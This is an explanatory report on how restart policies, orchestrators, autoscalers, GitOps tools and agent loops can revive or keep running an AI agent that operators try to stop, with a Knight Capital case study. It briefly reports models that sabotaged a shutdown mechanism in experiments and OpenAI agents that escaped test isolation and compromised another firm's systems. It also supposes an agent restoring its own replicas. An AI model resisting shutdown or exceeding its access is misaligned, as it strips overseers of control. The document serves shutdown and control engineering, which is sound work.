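# How automatic restarts, replication and orchestration complicate shutting down misbehaving AI agents

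## What has to stop when an AI agent is stopped

An AI agent is a software system in which a model, usually a large language model, chooses actions and an ordinary program carries them out through tools such as a database, a web browser or a payment service. Organisations already use agents to process documents, answer customers and write code, often with little supervision as they work. When an agent misbehaves, someone has to be able to stop it. Much AI safety research treats this as a question of whether a capable agent would let people switch it off.

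A more mundane difficulty is that agents run on cloud systems that engineers build to keep software going without human help. These systems restart failed programs, start extra copies when demand rises, and move unfinished work to another machine. They can also restart or replace a program that an operator has killed on purpose, just as they would one that had crashed. A deployed agent has several parts, so whether a stop succeeds depends on which of them the operator halts.

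### The parts of a deployed agent

A hypothetical online retailer uses an agent to handle refunds. Customers' requests go into a task queue, which is a stored list of work. Ten replicas, or interchangeable running copies of the agent program, collect requests from the queue. For each request, a replica sends the customer's message to a model that another company hosts. The model's reply names an action, such as looking up an order or refunding 40 dollars, and the replica performs it.

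The agent can also start two kinds of sub-agent. A policy checker compares the request with the retailer's refund rules. It runs inside the replica that started it and finishes within seconds. A parcel tracker runs as a separate job on another machine. It waits, sometimes for days, for the returned goods and then issues the payment. Killing a replica ends its policy checkers but not its parcel trackers.

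Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, describe an agent as a loop in which the model plans a step, the surrounding software (often called the harness) turns the plan into an action, and the result goes back to the model as new input. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, divides the harness into six components, including one that performs actions and one that stores saved state. Widely used products such as Claude Code and Codex share the same broad structure, according to *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), and give the model tools for starting, listing and terminating sub-agents. *SkVM* (2026) notes that some harnesses run sub-agents in parallel and others only in sequence. This difference affects how many running agents an operator has to find and halt.

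*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how to halt AI systems, points out that a model asked to send an email "emits a request and nothing more". The program that holds the email account sends the message. That program is ordinary software, however strange the model's output, so an operator can stop it by ordinary means, such as revoking a password or cutting a connection.

An agent's credentials and stored state can also outlast its program. Credentials are the passwords and digital keys that open outside services, and stored state is the record of how far each task has got. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, began its hosted agent service with everything in one container, a sealed environment for running software. If the container failed, the task was lost. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* lists this among the problems that a newer design solves. In that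 design, as Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* explains, a log of every event sits outside the agent program, so a replacement can read the log and resume from the last entry. Many of the credentials sit in a separate vault, and a proxy fetches them when the agent calls an outside service. The newer design makes the service more reliable, but ending the program no longer ends the task. However, an operator can cut off access at the vault without touching the program.

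### Desired state and the control loop

The remaining part is the orchestrator, the software that starts programs, assigns them to machines, restarts them and removes them. Kubernetes is a widely used example. An operator normally gives it a description of what should be running, called the desired state, rather than commands to start individual programs. The Kubernetes documentation calls each entry in this description a "record of intent", which the system constantly works to fulfil.

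A control loop does this. The Kubernetes documentation page *Controllers* explains the idea with a thermostat. Someone sets the thermostat to 20 degrees, and it keeps measuring the room's temperature and turning the heating on or off to close any difference. If someone opens a window to cool the room, the heating comes on again for as long as the setting stays at 20.

For the refund agent, the desired state is ten replicas. If an engineer kills any of them, the control loop starts replacements until there are ten again. To remove them all, the engineer has to change the recorded number to zero, but this doesn't stop the parcel trackers, because Kubernetes uses many control loops, each with its own records. For a one-off job, the desired state is a completed task, so the loop that manages jobs can replace a parcel tracker that stopped before its parcel arrived. The record can also change without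 a human decision. Kubernetes' *Resources + Controllers Overview* includes autoscalers, which adjust the number of replicas to the load, among the sources of the desired state that control loops carry out.

### Four meanings of "stopped"

When the retailer's engineers report that the refund agent has stopped, they may mean that one process has ended, that no copy is running, that no further action can take effect, or that they have undone what the agent did.

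Engineers can easily observe that a process has ended, but they learn little from it. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) explains that a process exit establishes only that one program terminated. That program's authority may persist in remote tasks, credentials, scheduled triggers or queues. An acknowledged cancellation establishes only that some service accepted or attempted the request.

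Stopping every copy of an agent requires changing the desired state and searching for sub-agents. The stop commands in current agent frameworks, the software kits developers use to build agents, often do less than this. *Airlock* (2026) compares several of them. Under A2A, a protocol for passing tasks between agents, an operator has to list tasks and cancel them individually, and the protocol guarantees only that cancellation will be attempted. CrewAI has no stop command, only limits on time and the number of steps. In Microsoft's Semantic Kernel, agents that have already received a message keep running after a stop command.

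An agent's actions can still take effect after every copy of it is gone. If a replica has asked the payment provider to send 300 refunds at midnight, the provider will still send them even if the engineers shut everything down at six that evening. Zhu and Wang construct a similar case in which the operator receives confirmation of the cancellation, revokes the original credential and sees the process exit. However, a queue has already accepted a message, and a remote worker turns it into a completed action. Conversely, the retailer could prevent new refunds by closing the agent's account with the payment provider, even while all ten replicas keep running and sending requests that fail.

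In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) says that an action takes effect at its commit point, after which the tool cannot revoke it by itself. An email reaches this point when the mail system accepts it for delivery, and a payment when the request captures it. An in-flight action is one that the agent has issued but that has not finished when the stop comes.

To rule out late effects, Zhu and Wang combine two measures. The operator retires the agent's authority at its source, so that nobody can issue new permissions under it, and installs a barrier at every service where an action could land, so that the service refuses anything resting on the old authority. In their tests, a late action got through after cancellation alone and after retiring the authority without barriers, but not when both measures were used. The suite had 17 cases and used no real outside providers, so it demonstrates the mechanism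 but does not measure how often such failures occur in practice. The result can also be "indeterminate". If a service offers no reliable way to query, block or expire its pending work, the operator cannot certify that the agent's authority has ended, even if a deadline has passed.

Undoing past effects is a separate job, which Zhu and Wang leave outside their definition. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), however, treats the ability to reverse an agent's actions as part of interruptibility. It makes whoever controls the execution environment responsible for halting the agent and, when necessary, reverting its effects. With refunds, this is only partly possible because the retailer may recover a mistaken payment but cannot unsend an email.

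Halting an agent can also leave problems behind. If a customer has already posted goods back and their payment disappears in the shutdown, they have lost both the goods and the money. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to halt "in a safe state" but, as Perez observes, does not define the term. A workable definition is that the agent has halted and its unfinished work does no further harm.

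### Six places to intervene

Perez identifies six places where someone can interrupt a running agent. Interrupting it at any one of them does not stop the whole system, and different firms usually control different places.

| Site | What a halt achieves | What it leaves | Who typically controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | No new output | Instructions already issued may still go ahead | Model provider |
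| Interfaces to tools and services | The program loses access to a tool | The program may retry, use another tool or take another route | Deployer |
| The program's server | The program stops on that server | Someone or something can start it elsewhere; the model stays available | Deployer or cloud operator |
| The model's servers | The model stops answering requests | The program keeps running, with tool calls already issued | Model provider |
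| The computer chips | Processors become unavailable | Existing export controls govern who acquires chips, not their operation | Chip maker or regulator |
| The power supply | The local equipment goes dark | Outside effects remain, and logs may be corrupt | Utility or data centre |

The retailer can act directly at only two of these sites, the tool interfaces and the program's server. The agent issues refunds through the tool interfaces, so closing its payment account does more to prevent wrong refunds than killing ten replicas that the orchestrator will replace, although a program that can also issue store vouchers may issue those instead. The model company could stop generating output for the retailer alone, whereas shutting down the model's servers would also cut off every other customer who relies on them. Either way, the replicas keep running and a payment request already sent goes through.

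Chips and power look attractive as last resorts because all software depends on them, but control at the chip is still largely a proposal. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, suggested in 2024 that chips should need a valid licence to run. Scribner (2026) reports in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* that the think tank believes existing versions of the technology would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them.

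*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) puts disconnection from the grid last on its ladder of responses because it is the least precise and the costliest. In two recent events, on-site backup power also kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. Cutting the power to stop the refund agent would shut down unrelated programs in the same building, and an orchestrator with machines elsewhere could restart the replicas there.

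Perez presents the six sites as a schematic list, not a shutdown sequence, and the list may be incomplete. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another during a test communicated through a shared repository of software components. Perez treats that channel as another site of interruption.

### Why a stop fails

Suppose the engineers notice a run of wrong refunds, try to stop the agent, and find an hour later that refunds are still going out. The infrastructure may have restarted the agent or continued its work. This can happen even if the agent has no ill intent or unusual capability and the model received no information about the stop.

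Khan shows that controls for pausing and stopping agents can fail even when no model is involved. He tested the approval, cancellation and timeout features of six widely used agent frameworks with small programs that contained no model, recording when each action took effect. None of the six fully delivered what its controls implied. Five let a human approve an action in advance, but in all five an action in a parallel branch went ahead while the first branch waited for approval. Khan also found cancelled runs whose actions took effect after the cancellation, and resumed runs that performed the same action twice. These results concern frameworks rather than orchestrators, but the problems arise in a similar way, when ordinary control flow continues or repeats work the operator believes is on hold.

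Refunds may also continue because the engineers cannot stop them, or because nobody has decided to. An engineer on night duty may have permission to restart replicas but not to close the payment account. People who are able to intervene still hesitate. Perez cites aviation, where pilots must abandon a landing if the approach is unstable, but do so in only about 3 percent of such approaches. OpenAI has tried to address this hesitation since its agents compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. Scribner reports that its responders must now pause suspicious activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes.

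The last possibility is shutdown resistance, in which the agent itself acts to prevent or delay its shutdown. Researchers have produced this behaviour in controlled experiments, including some in which models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Resistance requires the model to choose such an action and the program to carry it out, so it depends heavily on which tools and credentials the agent can use.

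These failures can look identical from the outside, so engineers need the logs to tell them apart. After a revival, the orchestrator's log lists new replicas and the model's output contains no attempt to prevent the stop. After resistance, the output includes the action that defeated the stop. If nobody decided to stop the agent, no stop order is on record. Each failure needs its own remedy. Revival calls for setting the replica count to zero, resistance for training the model to accept shutdown, and the lack of a decision for giving the night engineer authority over the payment account. The causes can also combine. If the retailer had given the refund agent a tool for editing the desired state, the agent could set the replica count back to ten, and the orchestrator would start the replicas as it would for any other authorised change.

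## Restart policies and control loops that bring a killed agent back

Suppose an engineer logs in to the machine where a refund replica is misbehaving and kills its process. Kubernetes has two mechanisms that can bring the replica back. One works on that machine and restarts the process in place. The other works across all the machines and creates a new replica if the old one is gone altogether.

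### From a killed process to a replacement pod

Kubernetes runs each replica in a pod, a unit that holds one or more containers and stays on one machine for its whole life. A program on each machine, the kubelet, manages the pods there. When a container's process ends, the kubelet applies the pod's restart policy. Under "Always", the default, it restarts the container after any exit. Under "OnFailure", it does so only if the process ended with an error code, and under "Never" it leaves the container stopped. The retailer can't choose a less persistent policy for its ten replicas because, according to Kubernetes' *ReplicaSet* documentation, sets of identical pods can use only "Always".

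The kubelet restarts a container immediately the first time it dies. If the container keeps dying, the kubelet waits longer before each restart. Kubernetes' *Pod Lifecycle* gives the delays as 10 seconds, 20, 40 and so on, up to a cap of 300. The delay resets once the container has run for ten minutes without trouble. An engineer who killed the replica every time it reappeared would reach the five-minute delay with the seventh kill, but one who killed it every quarter of an hour would see it restart immediately each time. Operators can also lower the cap on any machine to as little as one second.

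Deleting the pod triggers the second mechanism, the ReplicaSet controller, a control loop that maintains the number of replicas. The kubelet asks the process to terminate, waits up to 30 seconds by default, and then kills it by force. A program that ignores the request can go on issuing refunds until then. Meanwhile, the controller stops counting the deleted pod among its ten and creates a replacement, so deleting one replica can leave eleven running for up to half a minute. The replacement may start on a different machine, and it starts without the accumulated delay, which applies only to restarts inside the same pod.

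An engineer who doesn't want to wait can force the deletion, and Kubernetes then removes the pod from its records without waiting for the machine to confirm that the process has ended. The kubelet usually cleans up straight away, but Kubernetes warns that the program "may continue to run on the cluster indefinitely". If it does, the agent is still working but no longer appears in the list the engineer would check.

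### Crashes and intended kills look alike

A restart policy responds to exit codes and health checks, which don't show why a process was killed. Under "Always", the exit code makes no difference, so the kubelet would restart even an agent program that cooperated with a request to stop, finished its current refund and exited with the code for success.

Kubernetes can also restart processes that are still running, based on health checks it calls probes. A liveness probe tests at intervals whether a program responds, and the kubelet restarts the container after too many failures. Suppose the engineer freezes a replica instead of killing it, to examine what it was doing. A frozen program cannot respond, so if the retailer has set up a liveness probe, the kubelet soon starts a working process in its place, and the evidence in the frozen process's memory is lost.

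When a readiness probe fails, Kubernetes only stops routing traffic to the pod. That would leave an agent that waits for incoming requests idle, but the refund replicas would keep working because they fetch their own tasks from a queue.

Some tools let an operator mark a stop as intended. On most Linux systems, a service manager called systemd starts and supervises long-running programs. If an engineer stops a program with systemd's stop command, it stays down. If the engineer kills the process directly, the result depends on the restart setting and the signal. Under "on-failure", the setting the manual recommends for long-running services, the ordinary termination signal counts as a clean exit and the program stays down. The stronger kill signal, which no process can block, counts as a failure. systemd then restarts the program after a default delay of a tenth of a second, so an engineer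 who uses the stronger signal in an emergency stops the program only briefly.

Operators can also give systemd a list of exit codes after which it must not restart the program. Kubernetes has introduced comparable rules for individual containers, but only the kubelet applies them. The ReplicaSet controller still replaces pods that are, according to the Kubernetes documentation, "deleted or terminated for any reason". The rules can also fail on the machine itself, because the kubelet can lose its record of what has already run and run a container again. A newer feature allows one container's exit to trigger a restart of every other container in the pod, including those whose restart policy is "Never".

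### Restarts on a single machine

Many agents run on a laptop or a single server without an orchestrator, where a service manager or the container tool Docker restarts them. On Apple computers, the service manager is launchd. Apple's *launchd.plist* describes a setting, KeepAlive, that keeps a program running unconditionally, restarting it at most once every ten seconds by default.

A developer who used this setting described the problem on Apple's support forum, in *Can we disable KeepAlive temporarily for launchctl?*. The developer's script sent the process a termination signal so that it could clean up, then told launchd to unload it, but launchd restarted the program between the two steps. An Apple support engineer advised having the program register itself as busy, so that the unload command would give it a chance to clean up before killing it. This way, launchd receives the stop request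 before the program exits and doesn't restart it.

Docker's restart policies differ in how long a manual stop lasts. According to Docker's *Start containers automatically*, a container stopped by hand stays down only until Docker itself restarts under the "always" policy, but stays down after that too under "unless-stopped". If the retailer ran its agent under "always" and an engineer stopped it on Friday, a routine reboot on Sunday could restart it with nobody watching. Docker also warns against combining its restart policies with a service manager such as systemd, because the two conflict. Anyone trying to stop an agent managed by both would have to find and instruct two supervisors.

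### Configuration that restores itself

Many companies keep the desired state in a Git repository, a version-controlled store of files, and use a deployment tool such as Argo CD to copy it into Kubernetes. Argo CD adds another control loop above the ones already described, which compares the cluster with the repository. According to Argo CD's *Automated Sync Policy*, the tool checks for differences every two to three minutes by default when automatic updating is on.

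Argo CD's self-healing feature, which is off by default, also reverses changes that people make directly to the running system. It reapplies the repository's version after a default wait of five seconds. Panaversity, a teaching site, gives the example of an agent whose repository file specifies three replicas. Someone raises the number to ten by hand, and Argo CD puts it back to three. It would also reverse an emergency reduction to zero.

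With self-healing off, a manual change lasts longer but can still be undone. Argo CD normally applies each version of the repository once, and every commit creates a new version. If a colleague commits an unrelated change while the refund agent's file still specifies ten replicas, the next update restores them. The colleague may not know that anyone had stopped the agent.

### Four commands for stopping the refund agent

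The table compares the retailer's options when the repository specifies ten replicas, Argo CD updates the system automatically, and self-healing is on.

| Command | What happens next | How long the halt lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one replica's process | The kubelet restarts it in the same pod | No time at first; up to five minutes after repeated kills |
| Delete the replica's pod | The ReplicaSet controller creates another pod, perhaps on another machine | The replacement can start before the old process has ended |
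| Set the replica count to zero in Kubernetes | The controller removes all ten pods, then Argo CD restores the count | About five seconds; with self-healing off, until the next commit |
| Set the replica count to zero in the repository | Argo CD applies the zero and the controller removes all ten pods | Until someone changes the repository |

Only the last halt stays in effect, because no other loop in this setup overrides the repository. The third command can briefly leave more replicas running than before, because the ten old ones have up to 30 seconds to shut down and Argo CD may start new ones well before then to restore the count.

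The lasting command is also the slowest, because Argo CD may take three minutes to pick up the change and the replicas then have 30 seconds to shut down. If each replica pays one refund a minute, about 35 more refunds go out after the engineer makes the change. Triggering an update by hand removes most of the wait. Alternatively, the engineer can switch off automatic updating, set the replica count to zero in Kubernetes, and correct the repository afterwards. This works for an application configured individually, but if Argo CD's ApplicationSet feature manages the application, changing the switch on the application itself has no effect.

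If the engineer deletes the refund agent's file from the repository instead of writing a zero in it, the ten replicas will keep running by default. To protect against accidental deletion, Argo CD does not remove running programs whose files have disappeared unless the retailer has turned on automatic removal. Even then, a further safeguard prevents it from emptying an application completely.

### When one change can halt everything

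Control loops can also help keep an agent shut down, because they maintain a desired count of zero replicas as persistently as a count of ten. In a Kubernetes example, the desired count is three and someone creates two extra pods with the same label. The controller adopts the extra pods and immediately terminates them because they exceed the desired count. If the count were zero, the controller would also terminate any refund replica that a colleague or a forgotten script started under that label.

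This is a considerable advantage over unmanaged servers, where the engineer would have to find and kill every copy and keep checking that none had returned.

The advantage depends on the loop managing every copy, and ordinary practices create copies it doesn't manage. Engineers sometimes change a pod's label to take it out of service and study it. The controller then starts a replacement, while the original keeps running even if someone later sets the replica count to zero. Kubernetes also lets an operator delete a ReplicaSet and leave its pods running.

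Setting the replica count to zero keeps an agent stopped only if no other software, such as Argo CD or an autoscaler, raises it again. Within Kubernetes, a Deployment usually manages the ReplicaSet and can also reset its count, so an engineer needs to set the zero in the highest-level record that controls the number.

Finally, the control loop can stop an agent only on machines it can reach. If a machine loses its connection to the cluster, Kubernetes can list its pods as failed while their processes are still running. Disabling the orchestrator doesn't stop the agent either, because containers keep running when the kubelet stops. A count of zero in the records is good evidence that the agent has stopped on machines that are connected and reporting. If a machine has stopped reporting, the engineer has to cut off the agent's credentials or network access instead.

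### Loops that keep an agent working

Developers of coding agents have built restart loops for a different purpose. A model often ends its turn before finishing a long task, so a loop sends it back to work. One popular version, called the Ralph Wiggum technique, is commonly built in two ways, which have to be stopped differently.

The script wiggum.sh runs the loop outside the agent. Each round starts a fresh agent with the same prompt, and the new agent picks up the earlier work from the files. The loop ends when the model outputs an agreed completion phrase or after a set number of rounds. If the user sets neither, the loop "runs forever", according to the project's own description. Killing the agent only starts the next round, so the user has to stop the script.

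Anthropic's *Ralph Loop*, a plugin for the coding agent Claude Code with 196,527 listed installations, works inside the session. When the session is about to end, a hook (code that Claude Code runs at a set moment) blocks the exit and supplies the original prompt again. A cancel command ends the loop. Killing Claude Code should also end it, unless something else restarts the program, because the hook runs only when the program calls it.

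Either loop can override a model that is trying to stop. Suppose the model concludes that its task would damage a customer's data and ends its turn without the completion phrase. The loop cannot distinguish this from giving up too early, so it sends the same prompt again. This is the reverse of shutdown resistance, because the model stops and the surrounding program restarts it.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, supports blocking hooks too. A code change titled *[hooks] stop continuation & stop_hook_active mechanics* includes a demonstration hook that blocks the first attempt to stop, then uses a flag to allow the second. Operators can also use hooks to stop an agent. Anthropic says that in Claude Code, a hook that runs after a batch of tool calls can end the agent's loop before the next request to the model. The retailer could use such a hook to halt an agent once its refunds passed a daily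 total.

### Scheduled wake-ups

Someone can also mistake an idle agent for a stopped one. Anthropic's *Run prompts on a schedule* describes a command, /loop, that makes Claude Code run a prompt repeatedly. When a loop is waiting in a background session, Anthropic says to press Escape to stop it. Pressing Ctrl+C twice disconnects the user but leaves the loop running. The two actions look much the same to the user, who sees no further activity in either case.

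Where the schedule is stored determines what else will stop it. A /loop schedule belongs to an open session and is lost on a restart, while tasks in the desktop application are kept. Closing the laptop stops a /loop schedule, but cloud tasks run on Anthropic's own machines and continue even when the user's computer is off.

Claude Code can also resume by itself when a usage limit that paused it resets. A team that thought the pause had solved the problem could find its agent active again hours later. Background hooks can also wake the model, for instance when a long-running check fails. In a multi-agent system, a manager agent instructed to keep its workers busy would have a similar effect. An operator who halted one idle worker would also need to halt the manager or remove the worker from its list.

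### Agent Sandbox

Replica sets in Kubernetes are designed for interchangeable copies, but many agents are single, long-lived workspaces with their own files. They sit idle for hours and then need to respond quickly. Agent Sandbox, a project under development within Kubernetes, provides a record for such an agent. According to Kubernetes, it can shut down an idle workspace to save resources and later resume it where it left off. A pool of pods already running avoids the delay of about a second in starting a new one.

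Agent Sandbox's most useful feature for stopping an agent is a setting in its *Runtime API* with two values, Running and Suspended. While it is set to Running, a controller maintains a pod for the agent and replaces the pod if someone deletes it. When an operator changes the setting to Suspended, the controller terminates the pod but keeps the agent's stored files. Relabelling a pod could not both halt the agent and preserve its files for the investigator. The setting records only the intended state, so the operator still has to check a separate status field to confirm that the agent has been suspended.

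Suspension was designed to save money, though, and routine software may reverse it. If the retailer's system switched an agent back to Running whenever a customer wrote in, an emergency suspension would last only until the next message. The resumed agent would also get its old files back, including any that had caused it to misbehave. Changing the shared template the retailer uses to create agents would not fix those already in use, because the controller never replaces them to match a new template.

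Unlike a ReplicaSet, Agent Sandbox by default leaves a failed pod in place and reports that it has finished. Operators can choose automatic replacement instead, with delays that start at five seconds and double up to five minutes. However, a pod counts as failed only when its containers have ended and the kubelet will not restart them. Under the usual "Always" restart policy, the kubelet restarts a killed process before Agent Sandbox's default has any effect. An operator who wants a killed agent to stay down must also set the pod's restart policy to "Never".

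### Restart limits that hand over to a person

Some supervisors eventually stop restarting a process and leave a human to decide whether to start it again. Copes argues in *Design restart policy* that a restart policy should recover from real crashes and stop trying when a failure is permanent. Copes's example limits a systemd service to five starts in 60 seconds. Users can also cap the number of attempts under Docker's "on-failure" policy and the number of rounds in the Ralph loops. According to rickhigh in *Claude Code*, recurring /loop tasks delete themselves after seven days.

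The Kubernetes design proposal *KEP-5593* explains that the kubelet's growing delay between restarts prevents a misbehaving container from overwhelming the kubelet. The delay slows the restarts but does not end them. A sample listing in the Kubernetes documentation includes a pod with 200 restarts in two days and nine hours.

Engineers who care about availability may also remove a restart limit that would have helped keep a misbehaving agent down. *Add RestartSec directive and increase StartLimitBurst* (Allot, 2020) describes a service that restarted five times in quick succession, then stayed down until someone restarted it by hand. The change spaced the attempts ten seconds apart, expressly to prevent this. That is sensible for many services. In the Apple forum discussion, the program was security software, and the support engineer doubted that a second program watching for crash loops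 could do anything useful, since switching off the protection was probably not allowed. A refund agent, by contrast, can stay down for an hour if some late refunds are acceptable.

Restart limits count crashes, and an agent that pays the wrong customers may never crash. The retailer can have the agent program check its own totals and exit with a reserved error code when they look wrong. If systemd is configured not to restart the program after that code, the agent would stay down after a single exit. On Kubernetes, the "Always" policy would start it again, so the check would have to set the replica count to zero in the repository or block a restarted program from working until an engineer had cleared the alarm.

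## Autoscaling, redundant copies and failover

An autoscaler changes the number of replicas as demand rises and falls, so it can reverse a cut that an engineer has made by hand. The standard one in Kubernetes is a control loop that runs every 15 seconds by default. It compares a measurement, such as processor use, with a target the operator has chosen, and writes a new replica count into the desired state. Kubernetes' *Horizontal Pod Autoscaling* gives the rule:

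desired replicas = ceiling(current replicas × current metric ÷ target metric)

"Ceiling" means rounding up to a whole number. By default, the autoscaler makes no change while the measurement is within 10 percent of the target.

### Why a partial cut doesn't last

Suppose the retailer's target is 50 percent processor use and its ten replicas are running at that level. An engineer cuts them to four, hoping to slow the wrong refunds during an investigation. If the amount of work stays the same, each remaining replica's load rises two and a half times, to 125 percent. (The figure can exceed 100 because Kubernetes measures use against the processing power the retailer requested for each replica, and a replica can often use more than that.) The autoscaler's rule gives 4 × 125 ÷ 50 = 10, so it restores the original number. By default it can double the count or add four replicas every 15 seconds,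 whichever is more, so it goes to eight in one round and ten in the next, possibly undoing the cut in less than a minute.

To hold the agent at four replicas, the engineer has to lower the autoscaler's maximum to four. If the retailer keeps the autoscaler's settings in its Git repository, the engineer should make the change there, or Argo CD may reverse it. The replica count may no longer be in the repository, because the Kubernetes documentation advises operators who use an autoscaler to remove it from their files. Otherwise, each update would reset the count to the number in the file.

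Other defaults favour too many replicas over too few. The autoscaler adds replicas immediately but removes them only down to the highest count it calculated in the past five minutes. If it tracks several measurements, it uses the one that gives the largest count. If one of them is unavailable, it can still increase the count but won't reduce it.

These defaults suit a busy website but can increase the damage from a misbehaving agent. Customers who receive the wrong refund write in again, the extra messages raise the load, and the autoscaler adds replicas that make the same mistake, until it reaches its replica limit.

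### Idle or paused at zero

If an autoscaler's minimum is above zero and an engineer manually sets the number of running copies of an agent to zero, the autoscaler stops adjusting that number until someone changes it or the minimum. A cut to zero can therefore last longer than a cut to four copies, which the autoscaler can still reverse.

From version 1.37, Kubernetes lets the autoscaler itself reduce an agent to zero replicas by default, if the operator sets the minimum to zero (Kubernetes, 2026). This saves money when there is no work. Processor use can't be measured when no replicas are running, so the autoscaler needs a measurement that doesn't depend on them, such as the length of the task queue. When requests arrive in the queue, the autoscaler starts the agent again.

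A replica count of zero can now mean that the agent is idle or that an engineer has paused it. Kubernetes distinguishes the two with a marker, ScaledToZero, which the autoscaler sets when it removes the last replica. If the count is zero and the marker is absent, the agent stays paused.

Suppose the queue empties and the autoscaler removes the last replica. Ten minutes later, an engineer discovers the wrong refunds and sets the replica count to zero. According to Kubernetes' description of the mechanism, the command would change nothing, because the count is already zero and the marker is still there. The next batch of requests would start the agent again. The engineer can avoid this by deleting the autoscaler before setting the count.

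### Instance groups and serverless platforms

Some companies run each copy of an agent on its own virtual machine and have the cloud provider maintain the number of machines. According to AWS's *Manual scaling for Amazon EC2 Auto Scaling*, if an engineer terminates a machine from the general console, a replacement starts within a minute or two. A separate command can terminate machines and lower the desired number at the same time. It accepts a list of up to 100 machines, but if any entry is invalid, AWS rejects the whole request. An engineer with an out-of-date list could lose minutes this way.

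AWS's scaling rules also resume after a manual change, whereas manually setting the number of copies to zero in Kubernetes suspends the autoscaler. If the retailer has scheduled an increase for eight each morning, an agent that an engineer set to zero copies overnight would start again at eight. AWS suggests that operators may want to switch the rules off before making a manual change.

Google's instance groups pose a similar problem. Google Cloud warns that if someone deletes a machine through the ordinary interface instead of the group's own, the group may try to recreate it "at any time in the future". Operators can turn off these repairs, for instance to examine a failed machine.

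On a serverless platform, the provider starts copies of a program as requests arrive, so an engineer stops the program by setting the permitted number of copies to zero rather than by shutting down a machine. According to AWS's *Configuring reserved concurrency for an Event Function*, a limit of zero on its Lambda service stops a program from processing any events until someone removes the limit.

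Disabling a service blocks new work, but work in progress may continue. Google Cloud's *Manage Cloud Run services* explains that when an operator disables a service on Google's serverless platform, requests that have already started still finish. Even after an operator deletes a function, its running copies continue until they complete their task or reach their time limit. An agent halfway through paying a batch of refunds could therefore pay the rest.

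### Copies that a stop misses

Shutting down an agent can also leave some copies running. On Cloud Run, developers can use a tag to keep an older version of a service available, for example for testing. If a version is active only because of its tag, it keeps answering requests after the operator disables the service. Deleting the service removes every version, but only in one region. A copy in another region can have the same name, so an engineer who has disabled "refund-agent" in Belgium might not think to look for "refund-agent" in Iowa.

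The orchestrator's own list can also omit copies that are still running, for example after a forced deletion. SysEleven, a cloud provider, documents a command that removes all pods on a broken machine from the list at once. It says the containers left running most likely won't matter because the machine will be deleted. But an agent that can make payments could keep making them until then.

An agent has stopped only when its last copy has, so the slowest copy determines how long a shutdown takes. Suppose an agent that issues refunds runs as ten replicas, each paying one refund a minute. Nine stop within 30 seconds, but engineers take 45 minutes to find the tenth in another region. The nine pay about five more refunds in total, and the tenth pays 45. A complete list of regions could prevent nearly all of the tenth replica's 45 refunds, while a faster shutdown command would prevent five late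 refunds at most.

### Knight Capital's eighth server

In 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital lost more than 460 million dollars after a technician missed one of eight servers. The software was an automated trading program with no AI model. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the US stock market regulator, described the events in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight settled for 12 million dollars without admitting or denying the findings.

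In late July 2012, a technician at Knight Capital installed new code on seven of the eight servers that sent its customers' orders to the exchanges. The technician did not copy the code to the eighth, and nobody checked. The new code reused a setting that had once activated a feature called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. The setting now activated the new feature on the seven updated servers but still activated Power Peg on the eighth.

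Power Peg had counted the shares it traded and stopped when it had filled a customer's order. In 2005, Knight moved the counting function to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. When the market opened on 1 August 2012, the eighth server therefore kept sending orders after customers' orders had been filled. Within about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders had led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

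Senior staff saw the unwanted positions building up when trading began. The positions were in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could block orders. Knight's monitoring tool also fell behind under the heavy volume and gave inaccurate reports.

Knight's engineers looked for the fault while the system was still trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly. Those servers then began running Power Peg too, which made the problem worse.

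Knight undid its latest change, which is a common and often effective response to a software fault, but in this case it spread the faulty version to every server. Disconnecting all eight servers from the exchanges would have stopped the orders whichever version each was running. The SEC faulted Knight for giving its technology staff no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. It also found that a simple second check could have revealed the missed server. Similarly, if the retailer responded to wrong refunds by restoring an earlier version of its agent, it would change what the replicas do without stopping them.

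### A silent machine may still be running

Knight's engineers could reach all of its servers. A machine that has stopped responding is a harder case. Pacemaker's *fencing.rst*, part of the manual for a program that manages high-availability clusters, points out that other machines cannot tell whether such a machine has lost power or its network connection. Its programs have stopped if it lost power, but they may still be running if it only lost its connection to the cluster.

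The basic difficulty of failover is that the service stays down while the cluster waits to be certain the original has failed, but starting a replacement while the original is still running leaves two copies doing the same work. Engineers call this split brain. Two copies of a database can corrupt each other's data, and two copies of a parcel tracker could each pay the same customer.

Kubernetes handles an unreachable machine differently for different kinds of program. Ondat, a storage vendor, explains that for some controllers Kubernetes schedules replacements after a machine has been unreachable for 300 seconds by default. If it replaced a refund replica this way, the retailer could have ten replicas on the list and an eleventh still paying refunds on a machine that had lost contact with the cluster but could still reach the payment provider.

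Kubernetes offers a StatefulSet for programs whose copies each have a fixed identity, and it allows at most one copy with each identity. If a machine becomes unreachable, Kubernetes does not replace these copies automatically. According to Kubernetes' *Force Delete StatefulSet Pods*, an operator who forces the deletion of an unreachable copy is asserting that it will never contact the others again. If the operator is wrong, two copies with the same identity can run at once. When the connection returns, the kubelet on that machine carries out any pending deletion, so the missing copy may eventually stop.

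High-availability clusters use fencing to isolate an unresponsive machine before they start a replacement. A fencing device usually cuts the machine's power, but it can also cut off something the machine needs, such as its network connection or a shared disk. Red Hat's *Configure Fencing* calls fencing the only way to be completely sure that the data is safe, because an unresponsive machine may still be using it.

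Pacemaker's documentation says a fencing device must not depend on the cluster's own network, which may have failed. At least one device for each machine must have a separate power supply, and no device may rely on the target machine working properly. A tool that logs in to the machine and issues a shutdown command therefore doesn't meet the requirements, and the documentation says never to use one in production.

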